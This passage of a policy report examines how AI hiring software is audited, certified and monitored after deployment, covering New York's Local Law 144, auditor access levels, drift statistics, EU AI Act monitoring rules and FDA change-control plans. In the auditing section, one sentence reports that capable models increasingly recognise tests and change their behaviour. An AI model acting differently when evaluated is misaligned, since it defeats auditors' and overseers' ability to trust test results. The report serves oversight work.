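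The low number is weak evidence of how many employers complied. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 audit, which covered the two years to June 2025. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

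The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and data quality. Because both reviews covered only companies that had published something, neither shows how many employers wrongly published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more technical help and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to look into why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints.

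The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

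More inspectors should help with missing and defective audits, but they will still have to find out how much weight each employer gives a score. The AI Act handles a similar problem better by requiring providers who claim an exception to justify it in writing and register the system. If New York required the same of every employer that uses a hiring score, inspectors would at least have a written record to start from.

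### What auditors can find with different kinds of access

An auditor can calculate New York's ratios from a spreadsheet of past scores without ever running the software. Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its model. More access allows an auditor to answer more questions:

| Access | What an auditor can find | What may stay hidden |
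|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Error rates on the auditor's own cases; whether a different name changes a score | The cause of a problem; rare faults that nobody thought to test for |
| The model's internals | Which inputs affect a score; attacks that are hard to find by trial and error | Where the training data came from; how people use the results |
| Records of development | The sources of the data; failed tests; when the supplier set its thresholds | Whether the records are complete and the software behaves as they describe |

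*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, often called black-box access. Queries give direct evidence about the system, work for any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access, such as theft of the model. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, because a supplier could connect the auditor to a better version than the one its customers use. An auditor can check for this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model file with one from the customer's system. Results can also mislead because, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, the most capable models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour.

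Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Suppose the invented ranking model subtracts 15 points for one postcode. Germany has more than 8,000 postcodes, so an auditor who tries 300 at random has less than a 4% chance of finding the right one. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could see that the score depends on the postcode and then test every one. This is much harder for a large language model, because its parameters aren't labelled.

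The records might show why the problem arose, for example because the training data included a branch whose manager rejected everyone from that district. They can also show what the supplier left out of its report. If the supplier tested ten equally bad versions, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed is about 40%, and a report on that version alone would look fine. The people who kept the records may have omitted or falsified things, so the auditor should use the records to choose new tests and then run those tests on the software.

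An audit statement should state what access the auditor had. A finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence if it is based on 300 queries than if the auditor had a month with the model and the training data.

### The case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, bases its argument on what economists call a market for lemons. If buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers have little reason to offer it. AI suppliers are in a similar position, because careful and careless companies can make the same claims about their products. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital investors, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

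A company that discloses its product's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, so asking companies to disclose more doesn't solve the problem. This could explain New York's missing audits. Independent certification would let a careful company prove its claims in a form that buyers can compare.

According to the paper, certifiers should also look for benefits. None of the ten instruments it rates requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. For the invented software, such evidence might come from a trial in which only half of the chain's branches use the flags, to test whether the flags lead to jobs for suitable people whom recruiters had rejected.

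One objection is that companies don't yet have the evidence certifiers would need. The paper argues that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that a first level of certification could rely on these. This argument is less convincing for a small supplier of hiring software, which may have little more than an accuracy figure.

### Who pays the auditor

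The company that wants the certificate normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor.

There is good evidence from another field that auditors' independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories usually hired the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show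 which change mattered most.

Retailers could answer the objection by copying these arrangements. Several of them could pay into a fund, choose an auditor by lot and have a second firm repeat part of the work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* acknowledges that the industry can capture certifiers and recommends regular checks of whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

### Whether labels inform people

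A seal on a login page may persuade recruiters to check less, although few of them will read what the certifier examined. Defenders reply that a seal is meant to be a simple signal, because most buyers can't read a test report. They cite LEED, an American rating system for buildings, whose four levels non-experts can use.

LEED is a risky model for an AI label, however, because it lets a building's strengths make up for its weaknesses, as a single trust score does. A label for AI should set a minimum for every area and state beside the logo which use and version it covers and when it expires.

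Buyers may also ignore a good label and choose by price. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* treats this as the most practical objection, and answers that certificates have to be part of purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, spread this way. No law required it, but large customers began to refuse suppliers without it.

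### Whether regulation would be more legitimate

Unelected certifiers decide what counts as fair enough, whereas a law has democratic authority and also binds suppliers that would never apply for a certificate. The paper responds that law and certification can work together, with the law setting a minimum, standards turning it into technical requirements and certifiers checking the result. Certifiers can also start before a law is ready.

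Both sides have a point, but New York's experience should make supporters of regulation cautious. The city made audits compulsory but left their scope unclear, and this produced very few audits. European law leaves the assessment of hiring software to its supplier, but the chain can make a voluntary audit a condition of its contract. It can choose the criteria together with its works council, so that the people affected by the software have some say in what the auditor examines.

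A law that Connecticut's governor signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems against safety and governance objectives that the state defines.

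## Keeping the finding valid after deployment

A test result describes one version of an application, with the inputs, users and surroundings it had at the time. Suppose that in January 2028 the supermarket chain starts using the limited version of the invented software, which flags rejected applicants for a second look. An assessor could correctly find that month that it works well and treats people fairly, but the same finding could be wrong by September. The usual reason is drift, a change in data, users or surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable even if nobody changes the model.

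### What can change

| Change | In the invented example | What reveals it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | A job site starts sending CVs in a new layout | Comparing each month's files with the test data | Test the software on the new files, and send them to recruiters without a score until it passes |
| Different right answers | Automatic trucks make a forklift licence less useful | Managers judging a random sample without seeing scores | Collect new judgements, retrain the model and test it again |
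| Different user behaviour | Recruiters stop reading the flagged applications | Reading times and planted errors | Reduce the workload or improve the guidance, then repeat the test |
| An updated model | The language model's maker replaces it | Running the same CVs again and comparing the results | Keep the old version until the new one has passed |
| A new purpose | A manager uses the flags for apprenticeships, an excluded use | Comparing the vacancies in the logs with the AI profile | Stop that use until someone has assessed it |

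Changes in the inputs are the easiest to monitor, because the chain doesn't need to know which applicants are suitable. But a new CV layout may be harmless, so an unusual month is only a reason to run a test. A change in what the job requires is harder to notice, because the CVs can look the same as last year while the warehouse needs different skills. The chain finds out how applicants perform only if it hires them, so the managers' sample has to include applicants the software did not flag.

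*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that users learn from experience when to trust an AI system, and that an update can make this knowledge obsolete. Suppose recruiters have learned that a score above 90 nearly always means a good applicant. After the yearly retraining, similar applicants might score 80, and recruiters would pass over them. Announcing every update would overload users, so the paper proposes thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose and to whom. The supplier could, for example, notify recruiters whenever a new version changes more than 5% of the flags on a fixed set of applications.

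Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, cite a review finding that most monitoring focuses on technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, and neglects fairness and privacy. They recommend that organisations monitor the data, the model, the service that runs it and the surrounding application together. In the invented example, the model could work perfectly while an update to the recruitment system hides its flags from the recruiters' screen. They based the framework on the experience of companies and public agencies, gathered through interviews and workshops, and did not test whether organisations that follow it find more faults.

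### Control of dynamics

Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish two threats. Concept drift, as they use the term, means that the inputs or external conditions change. Model drift means that a model which keeps learning in operation gets worse because of what it learns. Five of the catalogue's six areas have a separate risk area for such changes, called "control of dynamics":

- Fairness: a new law forbids insurers to charge men and women different premiums, or a model picks up prejudices from data that users have labelled.
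- Transparency: the requirements for explanations change, or the methods that produce them do.
- Reliability: software that learned to recognise faces before the COVID-19 pandemic has to cope with masks.
- Safety and security: new attacks appear, or existing protection becomes less effective.
- Data protection: new background information makes it possible to identify people in data that had seemed anonymous.

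Autonomy and control has no such risk area, so an assessor who follows the catalogue closely could overlook recruiters who gradually stop thinking for themselves. The assessor should add repeated tests with planted errors to the monitoring plan.

The developer must decide how often to check the application and justify the intervals by how fast the relevant changes are likely to happen. For software that detects road users, Poretschkin and colleagues suggest that a yearly check for new kinds of road user, such as e-scooter riders, might be enough. The developer also defines which results would trigger a new evaluation. If the application no longer meets its reliability targets, the developer must tell the users or the people affected and, if necessary, update the application or shut it down in a controlled way.

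When retraining a model, the developer should examine the new data for bias, keep every version of the model and test each new version on old data as well as new, because a model can lose earlier abilities while it learns new ones. For the invented supplier, next year's training data will also include hiring decisions that the flags influenced. If the software rarely flags women, fewer women get jobs, and the next model has fewer successful women to learn from. The supplier should therefore include in the training data some decisions that managers made without the flags.

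Before launch, an assessor can judge only whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient, because there is no record yet of whether staff respond to warnings and complete the monthly checks. Poretschkin and colleagues want any assessment during operation to examine whether staff carry out the plan and whether it works.

A rehearsal can provide some evidence earlier. The assessor could take a month of old applications, replace a tenth of them with files in an unreadable layout, and see whether a warning reaches someone with the authority to switch off the flags. This wouldn't show whether anyone will still respond two years later.

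### How long a disadvantage can stay hidden

Suppose the software initially flags 20% of rejected men and 20% of rejected women. Then the rate for women falls to 15%, while the rate for men stays the same. The chain wants a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The number of applicants it needs in each group is

n ≈ [1.96 × √(2 × 0.175 × 0.825) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / 0.05² ≈ 905

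Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power, 0.175 is the average of the two rates, and 0.05 is the gap. If the chain rejects 150 men and 150 women a month, it needs about six months of data. By then, about 45 women will have missed a second look they would otherwise have had, and the test will still have a one-in-five chance of missing the gap. A larger fall would show up sooner. If the rate for women dropped to 10%, the test would need about 200 applicants per group, which the chain would have in six weeks.

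Checking more often doesn't solve the problem. If the chain tests each month's figures separately, each test has only about a 21% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. In a year with no gap, the 12 tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The chain should therefore set a lower threshold for looking into a problem than for switching the software off. It could examine three months at a time and start an inquiry if the rate for women is at least 4 percentage points below the rate for men. If the software treated both groups alike, this would cause a false warning in about 7% of quarters. If the true gap were 5 points, there would be about a 65% chance of a warning in the first full quarter. A recruiter would spend a few days reading to check a false warning, which is reasonable.

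The chain also needs safeguards that work without waiting for more applicants. Each month, the supplier can run the same 400 CVs through the software, once with men's names and once with women's. If the results differ from last month's, something in the software has probably changed, and the supplier knows within a day. This test would miss a change in the applicants, so recruiters should also reread a random sample of rejected applications that the software did not flag.

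Five chains of the same size could also pool their data and reach 905 applicants per group in about five weeks. But the pooled figures could hide a problem that affects only one chain, so the supplier should also check each chain's figures separately.

### Monitoring, logs and serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including information from deployers, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before the first sale. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, hiring software follows the internal control procedure, so no notified body checks whether the provider keeps to the plan.

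Deployers must monitor the system too, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use of the system.

A high-risk system must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This minimum is too short for the invented chain, which could be deleting logs from the month when the 5-point gap began before it has enough data to detect the gap. Keeping every application longer would intrude on applicants' privacy, but the chain can keep monthly totals for men and women and the version of each model. The Act does not list the individual events that hiring software must record, so the contract should list them.

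Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which can include discrimination by hiring software. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

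These deadlines suit a sudden incident, such as a robot injuring a worker, better than a slow decline in the number of women flagged. With such a decline, the supplier has a weak suspicion after one month and fairly good evidence after six, so it could argue at almost any point that it was not yet aware of an incident. Its monitoring plan should therefore specify which result starts an inquiry and how many days the inquiry may take.

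Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and reporting duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts as applying since 2 August 2026, two years before the design requirements for those systems. Manufacturers should not assume that they can wait until 2028 to start monitoring and reporting.

### When a change requires a new assessment

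If monitoring reveals a problem, the supplier will usually want to change the software, which may require a new conformity assessment. The Act calls a change that requires one a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

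The yearly retraining of the invented ranking model would normally not count if the supplier had described it in the original documentation. Using the software to choose apprentices would count, because it would change the software's purpose. An unplanned replacement of the language model is harder to classify, because the definition covers it if compliance "is affected", but the Act's preamble recommends a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. Under either wording, the supplier has to test the change to know whether it counts.

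For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission has not clarified whether drift counts as "foreseen" when the provider knows its limits but not what the system will do within them. The safer course is to document measurable limits, such as a maximum error rate for each group, and treat any breach as unplanned.

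When a company changes an application, the assessor should compare results before and after the change, whatever technique the company used. One new sentence in a prompt, such as "prefer applicants without career breaks", could do more harm than a month of retraining. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes to general-purpose models by technique, with new instructions or minor fine-tuning treated as insubstantial and extensive fine-tuning as substantial. This would be easy to apply, but companies could exploit a similar rule for high-risk systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might adapt a model through prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it can deny having modified the system substantially, even if the effect is the same. Deployers have a strong motive to do this, because whoever substantially modifies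 a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

### Whether it is still the same system

Ferrario argues that these rules depend on judging whether the changed system is still the same system that the provider assessed. In his example, the hospital's triage system, which sorts emergency patients, is retrained for a month after an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight.

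Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it has the same technical function, the same requirements for working properly and the same level of performance against them. The triage system fails this test unless the provider had planned the changes and its measure of performance allowed for them. The test is more precise than asking whether the system "feels" different, but somebody still has to choose the requirements and decide how large a decline in performance matters.

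Ferrario suggests combining measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness into a few broad levels, and reassessing the application only when it moves from one level to another. Small fluctuations would then not require a new assessment, and a temporary decline in one measure could be tolerable if the others stayed high. Like any single trust score, such a level could hide worse treatment of women, so each measure also needs its own limit.

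Small losses of accuracy can also add up over successive releases. Suppose the supplier releases a new version only if its accuracy is at most half a percentage point below the previous version's. After six releases, the software could be 3 percentage points less accurate, although every release passed. The supplier should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

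Copies of a system also raise the question of whether they count as the same system. The provider in Ferrario's example has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and a fault in one copy may or may not exist in the others. He notes that the Act has no criterion for deciding when two systems like these, which are not part of a regulated product, are the same. His checklist compares their purposes, requirements and current results, and records which evidence carries over and for how long. If an Austrian retailer used the invented software but flagged applicants from a score of 60 instead of 70, the evidence on how it reads CVs might carry over, but the evidence on how often it flags women would not.

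### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what results they must achieve. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a change that follows the authorised plan needs no new marketing submission. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the manufacturer record a change that does not achieve the required results and not implement it.

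The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software as a Medical Device* describes hypothetical intensive care software that sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more patients, and is allowed to release the retrained version if it passes the agreed tests. Later, the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer can't advertise this under the plan, because predicting instability is a different claim from detecting it.

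The AI Act's exemption for planned changes is similar to the FDA's, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while a supplier of hiring software in the EU approves its own. The supplier could write that it "may retrain or replace any model to improve performance" and then describe almost every later change as planned. An auditor or customer should reject such a plan unless it also sets the tests, the pass marks and the response to a failure. The plan should also limit repeated attempts at the tests, so that a version is less likely to pass by luck.

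### When the model belongs to someone else

A change control plan works best if the company that wrote it also controls the change. The invented supplier controls its ranking model but not the language model that reads the CVs:

| Part of the plan | Yearly retraining of the ranking model | New version of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The supplier knows the data and the method | The maker may disclose little |
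| When it changes | The supplier decides | The maker decides |
| Testing before release | Always possible | Possible only with early access |
| If the test fails | The old version stays in use | The old version stays only while the maker offers it |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents questions, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, that help providers of recruitment software show compliance. It concludes that a provider relying on another company's model may struggle to get the technical information it needs before and after launch. In the kind of software it examines, a model turns CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers that the software compares. If the model's maker replaces it, the provider has to recalculate the stored lists, because numbers from different versions may not be comparable. A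 provider that learns of the update too late could produce meaningless scores for weeks.

The supplier can still write a useful plan without knowing what is inside the new version. The plan could allow any version of the language model that misreads at most two qualifications in 628 fresh applications, passes the separate test on foreign certificates and treats men's and women's names alike. These tests take days, so the supplier could repeat them for every update. Testing how recruiters respond takes weeks, so the supplier would need to reserve it for updates that noticeably change the flags.

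Frequent updates also mean more failed tests, even for good software. A version that misreads only one qualification in 1,000 fails the test on 628 applications about 2.6% of the time, so with 12 such updates a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 27%. After a failure, the supplier needs time to investigate while the old version keeps running.

Advance approval therefore suits this kind of application only if the supplier can choose when to change model versions, gets enough notice to test the next version, and can operate safely without either version. If the maker of a hosted model can replace it overnight, the supplier can't follow the recommendation to hold back a change that fails its test, because the change is already in operation when testing begins. Running a downloadable model on its own computers would give the supplier control over the version, but it would then have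 to deal with security faults itself.

With the limited version of the invented software, the chain can simply switch off the flags and let recruiters decide as before, although some suitable people will lose their second chance in the meantime. A hospital can't as easily switch off an application it needs every minute, so the application's operator should not depend on a model whose version it can't control.
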